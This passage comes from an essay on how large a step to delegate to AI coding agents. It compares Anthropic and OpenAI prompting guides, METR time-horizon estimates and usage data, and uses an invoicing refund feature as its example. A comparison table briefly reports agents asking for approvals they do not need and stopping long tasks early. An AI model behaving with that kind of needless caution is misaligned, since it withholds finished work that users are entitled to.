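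OpenAI's advice about questions has also varied. Its tips for coding with GPT-5 include a sample prompt instructing the agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it afterwards, rather than ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex recommends more autonomy for evaluations but adds that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. If a developer copies settings that do well on a benchmark, the agent may therefore ask too few questions for ordinary work.

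OpenAI and Anthropic now advise users to remove old instructions. *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes Eric Provencher of OpenAI as saying that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its most capable models and kept the full version for older ones. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by 10–15% in OpenAI's internal coding evaluations of GPT-5.6 and cut token use by 41–66%.

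These changes mostly concern instructions about how the agent should work. An agent may no longer need an instruction to test every change to a page, and Willison (2026) passes on the Claude Code team's tip to let Fable judge when tests are worthwhile. The agent still needs requirements such as a 30-day limit on refunds, so deleting them to shorten a specification would misapply the advice.

Anthropic's own advice on examples isn't entirely consistent. Shihipar told Willison that removing examples from the system prompt was extremely helpful because the model was more creative without them. *Prompting best practices* still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of the output. The examples in the refund specification have a different purpose. They define required behavior, such as how to treat a $10.01 refund when only $10 remains, and the model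 should not be creative about that.

### Where the newest guides agree

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describe similar problems:

| Subject | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | It sometimes ends a long task with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. | It may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. |
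| Approval | Agents may ask for approvals they don't need. | It should prepare something the user can review before it asks for approval. |
| Old instructions | Users should review instructions written for earlier models. | Users should audit AGENTS.md and similar files, because the model is more sensitive to what they contain. |
| Subagents | It may start more than the task needs. | It may delegate less than the user wants. |

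Both guides suggest prompts that tell the model to finish the whole task, and this is their clearest point of agreement. Such prompts help a user who has already made the important decisions. Someone who wants to review the refund code slice by slice needs the opposite instruction, such as "Build slice 1, run its checks and stop." A prompt that always tells the agent to keep going could undermine that instruction.

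One of OpenAI's suggested prompts tells the model to finish all the work it is already authorized to do before it asks clarifying questions. This makes sense before a deployment, where the user can approve a finished change, but less sense when the answer affects the design, such as whether a manager must approve refunds. In the *SWE-Clar* experiments, agents did much better when they asked questions before writing code than when they alternated between asking and coding.

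GPT-6 has a feature called mid-turn steering, which lets the user correct the model during a large assignment without losing the work it has already completed. A user who notices a wrong refund limit halfway through can send a correction without waiting for the finished feature.

OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends treating the agent as a teammate to configure and improve over time, which is close to the single-prompt developer's approach of improving the repository. The latest guide, for GPT-6.2 Astra, continues the trend of removing old instructions. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that include "be concise".

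### What a 27-hour time horizon means for step size

Measurements of model capabilities support the move towards larger assignments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

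But a 50% chance of success is too low for most assignments. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every hour's worth of work. With a time horizon of $h$ hours, the chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then

$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

With a 27-hour horizon, the model would complete 90% of 4-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's figures don't establish that failures follow this pattern, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

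As with the eight refund requirements, splitting a job helps only if someone checks the work between parts. Suppose a user splits a 27-hour job into seven equal parts, notices every failed part and has the agent retry it once. Under the same assumption, all seven parts succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 75% if the agent attempts the whole job at once and retries it once after a failure.

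So a longer time horizon allows larger steps, but someone still needs a reliable way to recognise failure. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas a refund feature can be checked only after someone has written down the company's rules.

### What usage data show

Usage figures also show a move towards delegation. Wu told Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that works in Anthropic's Slack channels, now produces 65% of the code changes that the company's product engineering team merges. But a count of changes doesn't measure their size or difficulty. Wu described Claude Code, where a person works with the agent interactively, as better for the most complex tasks.

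An Anthropic analysis of roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions reportedly found that users made about 70% of planning decisions in a typical session, while Claude made about 80% of execution decisions. This fits Shihipar's method, in which the user helps make many decisions before the build and few during it.

Interruptions are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's research, Claude Code's own requests for clarification outnumber human interruptions by more than two to one when the work is most complex, but users may leave the agent alone either because the work is going well or because they aren't watching. Wu says users dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts out of five and asks whether to continue. They presumably wanted all five, so the pause gave them no useful decision to make.

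### Disagreements about facts and about the work

All these accounts have biases. Anthropic and OpenAI sell model use, so they benefit when customers give the models larger jobs, although their advice to shorten prompts goes against that interest because it reduces token use. Their employees also know the models unusually well and can ask the people who build them for help. Independent writers choose which projects to describe, and a striking success or failure makes a better article than an ordinary result. Shumer's review also includes a sponsor's advertisement.

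Experiments could settle some of the disagreements, which are about facts. The single-prompt developer thinks plans for complex tasks eventually break down and become work in themselves, while Shihipar plans before building. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without a plan, then measure the result and the user's time. They could also repeat Ronacher's project several times, with and without reviews between stages. Until someone does, one failed weekend attempt and one enthusiastic review are weak evidence about whole-project runs in general.

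Other disagreements arise mostly because developers are doing different kinds of work. The single-prompt developer wants to finish many well-defined tasks and is willing to throw away failed attempts, while someone exploring an idea needs frequent results to react to. Wu similarly says that for most products, knowing what to build now matters more and execution somewhat less, but that infrastructure still needs great attention to detail.

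The invoicing company could therefore use different step sizes for the same feature. It could ask for a throwaway refund screen in one prompt, with invented invoices and no connection to real payments, and lose little if the result is poor. But it should review each slice of the code that pays refunds. If an agent gets a tool that can move real money, Anthropic recommends that a person approve every call to it, even if the agent has done well before.
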